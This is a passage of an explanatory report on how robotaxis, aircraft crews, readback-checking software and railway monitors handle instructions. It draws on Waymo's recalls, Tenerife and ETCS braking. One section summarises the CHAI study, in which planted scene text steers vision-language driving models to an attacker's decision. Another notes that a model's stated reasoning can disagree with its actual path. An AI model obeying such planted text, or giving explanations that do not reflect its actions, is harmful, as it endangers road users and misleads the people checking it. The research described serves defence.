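The same thing reportedly happened on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The case led to one of two recalls Waymo filed in November. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian account of the filing, reports that a Waymo car halted at the stop line after an officer signalled it to stop. AutoSpies (2026), a motoring website, adds that crossing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, and the car rolled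 forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

The Straits Times reports that the car followed an officer's directions and that something then temporarily obstructed the officer. This supports AutoSpies's main point, though AutoSpies would be a weak source on its own.

Waymo had probably reported the same crash to NHTSA months earlier. The company's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) describes a collision in Austin in May, at 10:01 a.m., at an intersection where police were directing traffic. The day is blacked out, so the match is not certain. According to the report, the westbound Waymo car stopped, then entered the intersection after the cross traffic had cleared. An officer had directed a southbound car to enter. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the cars' front corners collided. The report gives the Waymo's speed as 8 miles per hour and lists no injuries, though both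 cars were towed.

The crash report does not mention an officer stopping the Waymo or anything blocking its view. Someone who read only the report would probably conclude that the car had misjudged a gap in traffic. If the two accounts describe the same event, the car's more serious mistake was moving against an officer's order, and this became public only with the recall.

An officer's order to stop holds until an officer cancels it. If the software decides whether to go from the current camera images alone, the car would wait only while the officer's raised hand is in view. Once a truck hid the officer, the software would treat an empty intersection as permission to proceed. The reported behaviour fits this pattern, though Waymo has not published the details of its software.

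The software seems to have lacked a way to remember the instruction. With one, it would record that an officer had stopped the lane and that nobody had released it. That record would stay unchanged when the car lost sight of the officer, and only certain events would clear it, such as a wave from the officer or a second officer taking over. A human driver remembers the instruction without effort when a truck blocks the view of the officer. Similarly, a flight crew told to hold short of a runway keeps holding when the radio goes quiet.

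The hard part for a designer is listing the events that cancel an order. An officer may walk away without releasing the car, which will block the road if it keeps waiting for a signal. Hogan adds, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, that the person directing traffic might not be a police officer, and that a real officer might send the car towards a road where its permit does not allow it to drive. In these cases the car may be wrong to accept the order, and remembering it would not help.

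Waymo began sending out a software update for hand signals in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times. Waymo said the update was meant to improve how its cars respond to manual commands at intersections. The cars may now store an officer's order, or they may only wait longer before moving. A longer wait would still fail if a large vehicle stopped in front of the officer for long enough.

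### Closed lanes and a rolling roadblock

The other November recall concerned closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars had been entering since the spring. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the early incidents. In six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off lanes with active construction.

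A driverless car can detect every cone in a row and still fail to recognise that the lane is closed. A program that avoids collisions treats each cone as an object to steer around and any gap wide enough for the car as a place it can go. To recognise the closure, the system has to interpret the cones together. Waymo gave two possible causes for the May incidents: the system failed to recognise the construction zone, or it put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, because the car may have recognised the instruction and still given something else priority. According to the filing, both causes may apply, but it does not give the number of cars affected by each.

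In one incident that month, a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove through a construction zone with police chasing it, Slade told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). He said he saw construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, but the car sped up. It eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. A passenger can choose the car's destination, but the warnings Slade saw could help only if the car's software recognised them too.

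Waymo stopped its freeway trips after the May incidents and began updating the software on 16 June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned roadworks, and made more remote assistance available for cars that entered them. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and all 3,871 cars covered by the recall had the update by 29 June.

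The incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026).

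The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind a rolling roadblock, which the California Highway Patrol calls a traffic break. As Hogan explains, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap ahead where crews can remove debris or deal with a crash. The Waymo tried to get past and, according to Rivers, drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked that too. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

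In a rolling roadblock, police may tell drivers to stay behind only by the way they move their patrol cars, with no sign, cone or hand signal. A system that treats a patrol car as one more slow vehicle could reasonably look for a way round it, and each time the patrol car changed lanes, it would appear to leave one open. Most human drivers understand that they should not overtake a police car weaving in front of them with its lights on, even if they have never seen a rolling roadblock.

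The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways on 11 November. Video of the roadblock had circulated widely, but the department's spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, gave the Associated Press a broader reason for the ban. He said the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. He also mentioned similar incidents on 18 May, the date given in Waymo's own filing.

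The department told CBS News that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. It will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. By the time the ban became public on 17 November, Waymo had also restricted freeway trips in its other markets. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. That description is hard to reconcile with Waymo's documents, which list 13 incursions in April and May and 11 more in October and November.

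Waymo filed the two recalls on 19 November. Each appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars, according to Rivers. The press accounts mostly agree with each other and with the official documents, but they get some details wrong. Hogan treats the two recalls as one and writes that a software update resolves it, but this is true only of the recall about police directing traffic. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for the other recall, about closed lanes, and had stopped using freeways. Potter writes that Waymo filed the earlier construction recall in June. Waymo's safety board decided on that recall in June, but the company filed it on 2 July.

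### Driving models that read the scene

Some developers hope to handle unusual scenes with vision-language-action models. These models take in camera images and text, such as a route instruction, and produce a path for the car, often with a written explanation. More conventional systems use separate programs to detect objects, predict how they will move and choose a path. A model trained on large amounts of text and imagery might correctly interpret a weaving patrol car even if no engineer had planned for one. In its two earlier recall reports, on school buses and construction zones, Waymo does not attribute the faults to such a model.

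These models can read text in the scene, so they can also mistake it for commands. The developer's prompt, the route instruction and the writing on a shopfront all reach the model as input, and nothing in the text marks which words the model should follow. A driver knows that "stop" on a red octagon is an order and that "stop here for coffee" is an advertisement. The model has to learn the difference from examples and may get an unfamiliar case wrong.

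*CHAI* (2025), by Burbano and colleagues, tested whether an attacker could exploit this weakness. The researchers placed misleading text in scenes shown to vision-language systems for driving and for drones, and also tried the method on a small robotic vehicle. In the driving test, the text produced the intended decision in up to 81.8 per cent of attempts.

The researchers searched for wording that would work, so the result doesn't measure how often an ordinary sign would mislead a car. They also tested a research system, whereas a commercial robotaxi has other sensors and maps that might contradict the text. Still, the test shows that someone can cause a version of the authority error by placing a false instruction where the camera can see it, without access to the car's software or radio link.

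A second problem is that the model's explanation can contradict the path it produces. The model might write "the bus has its stop arms out, so the car should wait" and then produce a series of positions for the next few seconds that takes the car past the bus. In some designs, a separate part of the model generates the path. Training can reward sensible explanations and accurate paths without making the path depend on the explanation.

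*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether a driving model's written reasoning affects the path it plans. The researchers trained models to write out their reasoning before planning a path, then removed different kinds of information. Planning became much worse without data about the car's own motion and route, but changed little without the written reasoning. In these models, the explanation seems to have been mostly a by-product. An engineer who read it would learn little about why the car moved, and a check that approved the written plan could miss a dangerous path.

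Developers can train a model's stated reasoning and its planned path to agree more closely. For *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), researchers at the chip company NVIDIA built a model that reasons in words and then plans a path, and rewarded it when the path matched the reasoning. This stage of training improved their measure of consistency by 37 per cent. The model also planned up to 12 per cent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path, which suggests that learning to reason can help in some designs. But the 37 per cent is a relative improvement, so readers cannot tell from it how often the car's path still contradicted its stated plan.

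## The view that a person should confirm every instruction

Supporters of this view want a person to approve each instruction before a vehicle acts on it, whether a controller spoke the instruction or an AI model wrote it. A person may know something the instruction leaves out. For example, a pilot cleared to descend may know that the ground rises ahead, and can refuse the clearance or ask the controller to confirm it. People can also judge which mistakes matter. A crew that reads back the wrong radio frequency will probably get no answer on it and call again, but a crew that turns left instead of right may be seconds from another aircraft. A person also has to answer for the decision afterwards, which gives them a reason to question an instruction that seems odd.

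A person's check of an instruction works only if the person has enough time and something reliable to compare the instruction with. The remote agent who answered "No" about the school bus in Austin had this role, and the car still drove past the bus. Aviation has the longest experience of making people confirm instructions, and researchers have measured how often its main method, the readback, succeeds.

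### The four steps of a readback

The controller gives an instruction, the pilot repeats it, and the controller checks the readback and corrects any mistake. For example, if BAW123 is cleared to flight level 80 after passing RIVER but the pilot reads back "flight level 60", the controller says "negative", gives the instruction again and waits for a second readback.

When the readback is right, the controller usually says nothing more, so the pilot can't tell whether a silent controller checked the readback or was busy and barely heard it. In *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues use the term "hearback error" for a wrong readback that the controller doesn't notice and correct.

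In Annex 11 to its founding convention, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international flying rules, requires pilots to read back route clearances and any instruction to enter, land on, take off from, hold short of, cross, taxi along or backtrack on a runway. They must also read back the runway in use, altimeter settings, transponder codes, levels, headings and speeds. They may either read back other clearances, including conditional ones, or acknowledge them in a way that clearly shows they have understood and will comply.

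Conditions fall under the looser rule, which is odd given how much can depend on them. In the BAW123 example, the pilot has to repeat the level because levels are on the list. A careful pilot would also repeat "after passing RIVER", and a careful controller would insist on it, but the international list protects the condition less than the level.

### How Tenerife changed the words

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife, killing 583 people. Humans gave and received every instruction. The KLM aircraft was at one end of the runway, ready to depart, while the Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing towards it on the same runway.

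The controller gave the KLM crew the route to fly after take-off. This route clearance contained the word "take-off" but was not permission to take off. As the first officer read it back, the captain began the take-off run, and the first officer ended the readback with "we are now at take-off". The controller seems to have understood that the aircraft was in position and waiting. He answered "OK", and after a short pause told the crew to stand by for take-off. At that moment the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered with each other, so the KLM crew heard the "OK" clearly but mostly a squeal after it.

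The first officer had read back the route correctly. The danger came from words he added, which the controller had not said but seemed to approve by answering "OK". Controllers and pilots now use "take-off" only for the clearance to take off and its cancellation, and use words such as "departure" for everything else. A crew that has heard only "departure" should know that it does not yet have permission to take off. Standard wording like this removes an ambiguity before anyone has to notice it, which helps because the person checking may share the misunderstanding.

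The KLM flight engineer did ask whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear of the runway, after hearing its crew promise to report when it was. The captain said that it was clear. The engineer had used context as supporters of human confirmation hope people will, but he could not stop the aircraft, and the captain, who could, was already sure the runway was clear. Airlines later trained junior crew members to challenge captains more firmly, and captains to listen.

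The new wording did not end misunderstandings on runways. On 2 January 2024, a Japanese coast guard aircraft entered a runway at Tokyo's Haneda airport and a landing airliner hit it, killing five of the six people on the smaller aircraft. *SCOPE* attributes the collision to the coast guard crew mistaking information about their place in the departure queue for permission to enter the runway. The controller, also a person, had told them that they were number one and should taxi to a holding point. They read this back correctly, according to the published transcript, so comparing the two transmissions would not have revealed the misunderstanding.

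### Clearances sent as text

Controllers can send some clearances as text through a system called controller–pilot data link, mainly to aircraft over oceans or at cruising height. The controller picks a standard message, fills in the values and sends it to one aircraft. The pilot reads it on a cockpit screen and presses a button to accept it ("wilco", for "will comply"), refuse it or ask for more time.

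Sending a clearance as text avoids problems with accents, static and blocked transmissions. The message goes only to the aircraft that the controller selected, so a crew with a similar callsign can't answer by mistake. It stays on the screen, so a pilot who forgets the details can reread it. A monitoring program can also read the clearance directly, without a speech recogniser that might mistake a waypoint's name for ordinary words.

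The controller can still choose the wrong aircraft or type the wrong level, and the pilot can still misread the message or set the autopilot incorrectly. A pilot who reads "at RIVER, climb to flight level 350" may notice the level but miss "at RIVER" and climb immediately. A spoken readback might expose this mistake, because the pilot would probably leave out RIVER. Pressing "wilco" doesn't expose it, because the button sends the same answer whatever the pilot understood.

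Text also takes longer than speech, so controllers use the radio for anything urgent. Other crews can't overhear text messages. The KLM flight engineer became doubtful only because he could hear the Pan Am crew's reply on the radio.

### How often readbacks fail

Helmke and colleagues collect the results of several older studies of controllers and pilots, mostly American and from the 1990s. Depending on the study, between one communication in a hundred and one in sixteen contained an error. En route controllers caught about 90 per cent of wrong readbacks, tower controllers 63 per cent and approach controllers 50 per cent.

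If one exchange in a hundred contains a wrong readback, then at these rates about one error would go uncorrected in every 1,000 exchanges en route, four in the tower and five on approach. Many of these would be harmless. More than a third of the en route errors concerned a change of radio frequency, and the crew would normally discover such an error when nobody answered. The rates may also understate how many errors controllers notice, because recordings capture only the corrections they make aloud. A controller can hear a small discrepancy in speed, decide that it doesn't matter and say nothing.

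Even with these allowances, the pattern counts against adding more human confirmation. Helmke and colleagues write that missed errors seem to rise in proportion to the number of transmissions in a given period. Controllers check readbacks least reliably when traffic is heaviest, and every extra confirmation adds another transmission. The controller at Reagan National had 29 transmissions in the two minutes before the collision, which left little attention for another.

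Pilots make more mistakes when instructions are long or complicated and when controllers depart from standard wording. About a fifth of communication errors involve similar callsigns on the same frequency. Shorter instructions and more distinct callsigns would reduce these errors and, unlike a second round of confirmation, would not give the controller more to listen to.

### What the 80 per cent figure measured

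Papers on readback monitoring often link about 80 per cent of aviation incidents to miscommunication, but they word the claim differently. Helmke and colleagues write that miscommunication between controllers and pilots causes roughly 80 per cent of incidents or accidents, citing a 2004 Airbus briefing note. The introduction to *SCOPE* calls miscommunication a causal or circumstantial factor in about 80 per cent, citing a NASA survey through SKYbrary, an aviation safety website. The paper's abstract links the 80 per cent to readback anomalies, a much narrower category.

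Both appear to trace back to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA programme that collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others about things that went wrong. In an early NASA analysis published in 1981, Billings and Cheaney found problems with the transfer of information in more than 70 per cent of these reports. Their category was far broader than wrong readbacks and included information that nobody passed on.

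A figure like the 80 per cent one measures the share of reports that mention a communication problem. People choose what to report, and most reported events end without harm, so the reports are not a fair sample of accidents. A report can also mention a garbled call that contributed little to the outcome. The figure is reasonable evidence that communication problems are common in what crews and controllers report. It cannot be used to estimate how many accidents a readback monitor would prevent, and *SCOPE*'s abstract is wrong to apply it to readbacks.

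### Software that listens to readbacks

Software might help a controller who misses between a tenth and a half of wrong readbacks to catch more of them. Helmke and colleagues built such software in a European research project called HAAWAII. It follows both sides of the radio exchange and is meant to alert the controller when a readback does not match the instruction. The controller would still decide whether to correct the pilot.

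The software converts the controller's instruction and the pilot's readback into structured commands and compares the fields, because a correct readback may share few words with the instruction. In one example, a controller tells a British Airways flight to reduce speed to 180 knots until four miles from a beacon, then contact the tower on 118.700. The pilot correctly answers "one eighty to DME four tower one eighteen seven speed bird two thousand".

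The software also tracks which stage of the exchange each flight has reached. After an instruction, it waits a set time, such as 30 seconds, for that flight's readback, and marks the readback as missing if none comes. This simple version classified between 85 and 90 per cent of exchanges correctly. The researchers then added rules for harder cases, such as a controller who has already corrected the mistake, or a pilot who reads back a command that nobody gave. The rule for commands that nobody gave might have caught "we are now at take-off", provided the software treated the phrase as a command and not as a report of the aircraft's position.

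Helmke and colleagues tested the software on 7.7 hours of speech from the operations room of Isavia, which manages Iceland's airspace. The recordings contained about 2,200 exchanges, 87 of them with a readback error. To find out which stage introduced mistakes, the researchers ran the software on commands that people had checked, then on transcripts that people had typed, and then on the output of a speech recogniser. In the last test, they also used a neural network to confirm or reject some of the alarms.

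| Input to the software | Errors detected, out of 87 | False alarms | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands checked by people | 84 (97%) | 19 | 18% |
| Transcripts typed by people | 82 (94%) | 113 | 58% |
| Speech recogniser's output | 71 (82%) | 145 | 67% |

Helmke and colleagues call the last column the false alarm rate. The term can also mean the share of correct readbacks that a check wrongly flags. Measured roughly that way, as a share of the exchanges without an error, the rate was about 7 per cent. Errors are so rare that wrongly flagging even this small share of correct exchanges made two-thirds of the alarms false.

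Most of the false alarms occurred because the software misinterpreted the words, and it raised 113 even with perfect transcripts. Like language models, it had trouble with conditional instructions. Icelandic controllers, for example, say "on conversion" to mean that a crew should change speed only when it switches from one way of measuring airspeed to another, possibly twenty minutes later. The software ignored the phrase until Isavia's controllers used it in a trial and the researchers added a rule for it.

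In that trial, in May 2022, six controllers acted out 76 exchanges, 51 of them with deliberate errors. The software again detected 82 per cent of the errors, and 13 per cent of its alarms were false. (The paper's abstract gives 80 and 11 per cent.) The share of false alarms was lower than in the operations room, but this does not show better performance, because two-thirds of the exchanges contained an error and most alarms were therefore likely to be right. The software wrongly flagged 6 of the 25 correct readbacks, or 24 per cent, a larger share than in the operations room.

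Helmke and colleagues compare their software's 82 per cent detection rate with the 50 to 63 per cent of errors that approach and tower controllers catch. But the Icelandic recordings came from en route airspace, where they say controllers catch about 90 per cent. The software could still help if it caught errors that controllers miss. If the software and the controllers missed errors independently, together they would miss about 2 per cent. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because noisy transmissions are hard for both.

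About half of the 87 errors were missing readbacks, which a controller may reasonably let pass. The researchers counted errors "according to the book" and did not test which ones a controller would want to hear about. They write that someone has to decide which errors to report before further technical work, and that only simulations with controllers can show whether so many false alarms would make the tool unusable.

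### How SCOPE checks a readback

Since interpretation produced most of HAAWAII's false alarms, a language model might do better. *SCOPE*, published in May 2026, combines one with a small classifier. The classifier takes the instruction and the reply and provisionally labels the readback as correct, incorrect, incomplete or non-standard. It is an *open-set* classifier, so it labels an exchange unknown if it is too unlike the training data, instead of forcing it into the nearest group. This matters because many replies on the radio are not readbacks. If a controller asks for a heading and the pilot gives one, there is no instruction to compare the reply with.

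The system then retrieves up to four worked examples per group for the language model. It finds past instructions similar to the new one and picks a varied set of replies to them. Finally, the model extracts the callsign, heading, runway and other details from both transmissions, compares them, and keeps or rejects the classifier's label. In one case, a controller told flight CCA 118 to turn to heading 330. The pilot read back "30" and gave the callsign as CCA 1118. The classifier accepted the readback, but the language model rejected it and named both errors in its explanation. A controller can judge an alert with this kind of explanation faster than a warning light alone.

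The system labelled 91.05 per cent of 1,140 test exchanges correctly, compared with 87.02 per cent for the classifier alone and 73.77 per cent for the language model without the classifier. The combination helped most with incorrect readbacks, where the share labelled correctly rose from 72 to 91 per cent. These figures measure how well the system sorts exchanges into five groups, not the share of errors it would catch on the radio.

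The system also reportedly corrected 488 of 505 anomalous readbacks, or 96.63 per cent. It corrects a readback by taking the controller's instruction and moving the callsign to the end. This will nearly always produce good wording once the system has correctly flagged a readback, but if the controller's instruction is wrong, the correction will repeat the error. The counts are hard to reconcile, because the test set contained 507 faulty readbacks, 268 of them in the incorrect group, but the correction results list 284 incorrect readbacks. The 505 may be the readbacks that the system flagged, in which case the 96.63 per cent would leave out the errors it missed.

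The researchers created the errors in *SCOPE*'s test by altering correct readbacks from Chinese air traffic, changing a value, removing an item or rewording the reply. HAAWAII's results suggest that tests on such data can overstate how well a system detects real errors. Its neural network detected 98 per cent of artificial errors but only 43 per cent of the real ones in the operations room. Part of that drop occurred because nobody had trained the network to recognise missing readbacks, which made up half of the real errors. *SCOPE*'s test does include incomplete readbacks, but it used text transcribed by trained controllers, so it left out the mistakes of a speech recogniser.

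Speed is another obstacle. A smaller version of the model takes 3.17 seconds per exchange and labels 88 per cent correctly. Aircraft take an average of 4.7 seconds to respond to an instruction, so the researchers conclude that an alarm could come in time. That would leave the controller about a second and a half to read the alert and call the pilot, minus the time needed for speech recognition. A later alarm would often still be useful, because an aircraft that has begun a wrong climb takes time to get near another. There may be no such time on a runway, and among the high-risk instructions the system was least accurate there, at about 93 per cent for take-off and line-up clearances. The researchers have not yet tried the system in live operations.

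### SMART and the person who decides

With SMART, the FAA's new planning tool, a person is supposed to check each decision before it becomes an instruction, whereas readback monitors check whether an instruction was received correctly. SMART recommends routes and schedules to traffic managers, who plan the flow of aircraft across a region, while controllers keep individual aircraft apart. FedScoop reported at the launch that the tool predicts demand and weather hours, days or even weeks ahead. It is not meant to improve safety.

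Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, the software's developer, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the software does the computation and a human operator makes every decision.

Don Beyer, a Democrat whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for the FAA to suspend the tool on the day it launched. In his office's statement, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026), he said he had learned that controllers were not consulted on the design and received no training before the launch. He wanted feedback from controllers and independently verified stress tests first. The controllers' union said it could not comment on how SMART would affect its members because it had played no part in designing, testing or introducing it, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

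Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported on 2 October that a conversation with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries. A week later, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, Beyer helped lead a letter asking the FAA to pause the tool. The signatories wrote that they had seen no safety evaluations and that some frontline staff had heard about the tool only days in advance or not at all (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Other House Democrats then asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate.

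Buckendorf and Beyer are mostly answering different questions. Buckendorf describes who has the authority to decide, and nothing in the published accounts contradicts him. Beyer and his colleagues ask whether the people with that authority know enough to use it. A controller checking a readback knows the right answer because they have just spoken it. A traffic manager has to judge a suggested route from experience and the tool's own forecasts, with no known answer to check it against. Without training, the manager may simply accept what the software proposes, which psychologists call automation bias. The manager has more time than a controller, though, because the plans concern traffic hours ahead.

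Beyer's complaint about controllers is weaker if, as the FAA maintains, they never use the tool. But changed routes still bring aircraft into their airspace. According to MeriTalk, Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, said on 1 December that key aviation labour groups were contradicting the FAA's assurances. CNA reported that the lawmakers who wrote to the FAA in November also cited reports of retaliation against employees who had raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment publicly on the letter.

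The same letter mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the FAA extended SMART to the whole country. CNA attributes the stop to a telecommunications fault and does not report that SMART was involved.

According to MeriTalk, Bedford told the 1 December hearing about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. His example concerns the quality of the forecasts and doesn't show how carefully anyone reviews the tool's suggestions. How many suggestions managers reject, and why, would be better evidence that a person is really deciding.

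## The view that an independent system should block wrong movements: railways and roads

Supporters of this view want an independent monitor to check each proposed movement against a few conditions, such as whether the track ahead is empty, and to block the movement if any condition fails. The result would be the same whether the instruction came from a tired signaller, a language model or an impostor with a radio, because it depends on the state of the track.

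The argument is strong because the monitor is simple. A monitor with a few yes-or-no inputs has to handle only a limited number of situations, so engineers can check them all, whereas nobody can list everything a language model might do with every possible sentence. Engineers can then change the model without having to prove anything new about it. The readback studies show that human confirmation offers no comparable assurance.

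Railways have used such monitors since the 19th century and provide the best evidence for this view. The railway systems described below do not rely on AI.

### Interlocking at a small junction

An interlocking connects a railway's signals with its points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another, so that a signal can show green only if the route beyond it is safe. The first came into use in England in 1843. Early interlockings used steel bars to stop a signaller from pulling a lever that conflicted with another, while modern ones use software.

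*Why does it fail?* (Eriksson, 2026) describes a small railway where signal 21 stands in front of a set of points. A train continues onto track 1 if the points lie to the right and onto track 2 if they lie to the left. The signal may show green only if the interlocking has reserved the route, the points are in the correct position, no other train is on any part of the route, and no other reserved route overlaps it.

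| Route requested | Situation | Signal 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | Points to the right, route empty, no other route reserved | Green |
| Track 1 | A train is standing on track 1 | Red, because the route is occupied |
| Track 1 | The points have stuck halfway | Red, because the points do not lead to track 1 |
| Track 1 | A train from the far end has a reserved route onto track 1 | Red, because the routes overlap |
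| Track 2 | A train is standing on track 1, but the points lie to the left and track 2 is empty | Green |

The overlap check protects against the kind of mistake made at LaGuardia, where the controller seems to have forgotten an earlier clearance. A signaller at this junction could also forget the first train, but that train's reservation would still keep the signal red for the second.

Eriksson's rule for signal 21 has eleven yes-or-no inputs, which allow at most 2,048 combinations. To show how engineers find a fault in such a rule, he deleted the check that track 1 is empty. He then used a solver, a program that searches for any combination of inputs that breaks a requirement. The solver found one in which the signal was green and the points led to track 1, where a train was standing. An engineer running an ordinary test would have had to think of that situation first. Real interlockings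 have far more inputs, but Eriksson writes that modern solvers can handle problems with several million variables.

A proof of this kind covers only the logic. If an installer connects the detector on track 2 to the input for track 1, the rule is still correct but the signal may show green for an occupied track. The Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, warns in its *safety strategy chapter 11* that fallible people design, install, test and maintain signalling. Modern interlockings have also become less independent, because the signaller now requests a route with a couple of clicks and the same software checks the route and moves the points.

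### Stopping a train before the end of its authority

A train can pass a red signal if the driver misses it. Modern train control therefore gives each train a movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a stated point. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a computer on the train receives this authority from trackside equipment and calculates whether the train can still stop before that point. If the driver does not brake in time, the computer applies the brakes.

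The American equivalent is positive train control, which Congress made compulsory on many main lines in 2008. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, it was operating on all 57,536 required route miles by the end of 2020. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) explains that the system intervenes when crews fail to comply with their movement authority or a speed restriction. It must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, entry into established work zones, and movement through points in the wrong position. It is not required to prevent a collision with a lorry stuck on a level crossing, so even on railways the system covers only certain dangers.

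Suppose a train is approaching the end of its authority at 40 metres per second (144 km/h), and its emergency brake reduces its speed by 0.7 metres per second every second. Once the brake is fully on, the train needs this distance to stop:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{40^2}{2 \times 0.7} \approx 1{,}143 \text{ metres}$$

Here *v* is the speed and *a* is the deceleration. The computer has to act earlier than this because brakes take time to reach full force. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) allows 3.5 seconds for this in its example of a conventional passenger train. It also gives the driver nine seconds between the first instruction to brake and the point where the train would exceed its permitted speed, then four more before the emergency brake comes on. If the driver of the 40 m/s train did nothing, these times would produce the following sequence:

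| Distance to the end of authority | Event |
|---|---|
| 1,803 m | The cab display tells the driver to brake |
| 1,443 m | The train begins to exceed its permitted speed, and a warning follows |
| 1,283 m | The computer applies the emergency brake |
| 1,143 m | The brake reaches full force |
| 0 m | The train stops |

The computer repeats the calculation several times a second, so a driver who brakes early enough never triggers the emergency brake. If the train has already slowed to 20 metres per second, it can come within about 356 metres of the limit before the computer intervenes. These distances are based on perfect speed measurement. The agency's example allows for an error of about 3 per cent, which would move the intervention point roughly 70 metres further back.

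ETCS also bases its calculations on weaker braking than the train normally achieves. In the agency's example of a high-speed train, the calculation uses only about 70 to 75 per cent of the normal emergency deceleration, to allow for wet rails and variation between brakes. Even so, the agency describes braking on wet rails as extremely difficult to model.

The safety target for the equipment on the train is no more than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. A dangerous failure here means that the equipment does not command the brakes when it should, given the information it received. The target does not cover failures of the brakes themselves or mistakes in that information. The agency points out that people often misread this figure.

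Engineers can check some of the information in advance. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes testing trackside data against rules drawn from the ETCS specifications. It also mentions a field demonstration in which Hansen, Leuschel and colleagues controlled real trains directly with a formal mathematical model. The model responded to each event in 0.03 to 0.14 seconds. Running the model itself removes the risk of a programmer making mistakes when translating it into ordinary code.

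The safety margins mean that trains have to run further apart. The agency's high-speed train, travelling at 300 km/h, needs about 7.5 kilometres to stop after the first instruction to brake. Some interventions are also unnecessary. In *ETCS Braking curves*, the signalling manufacturer AŽD found that the computer can intervene even when a train is already braking gently and would stop, for example, 30 metres before the limit. The company blames two assumptions in the calculation that it considers too restrictive.

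### A safe following distance for cars

A car has no reserved track, so a monitor has to work out how much room the car needs from the movements of the vehicles around it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance technology. RSS expresses five common-sense rules as mathematics, including not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is limited. For one car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is:

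$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}} \right]_+$$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- $b_{\text{rear}}$ is the least the rear car will brake afterwards.
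- $b_{\text{front}}$ is the hardest the front car may brake.
- The plus sign after the bracket means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can, at 8 m/s², while the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² for its response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres in that half-second and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop, for a total of about 65.4 metres. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap has to be at least 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of travel.

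If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has half a second to respond. It must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. This provably prevents a collision, because the gap must become too small before the cars can collide, and when it first does, the rear car still has just enough room to stop. With several cars nearby, the monitor does the calculation for each one separately and applies the strictest limit, so heavier traffic does not complicate the reasoning.

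Other researchers have formally verified RSS. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) bases its proof for cars in the same lane on the condition that they must always have enough room to stop before colliding. It analyses cars moving in the same direction separately from cars moving towards each other, and assumes that a car stops completely before switching between forward and reverse.

RSS limits how a car moves regardless of why it is moving. In the Waymo crash at the intersection where police were directing traffic, the other vehicle reportedly came out from behind an obstruction. A monitor applying the RSS rule about limited visibility might have slowed the Waymo enough to prevent the collision, even if the software was no longer tracking the officer.

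### Putting a check behind a learned driver

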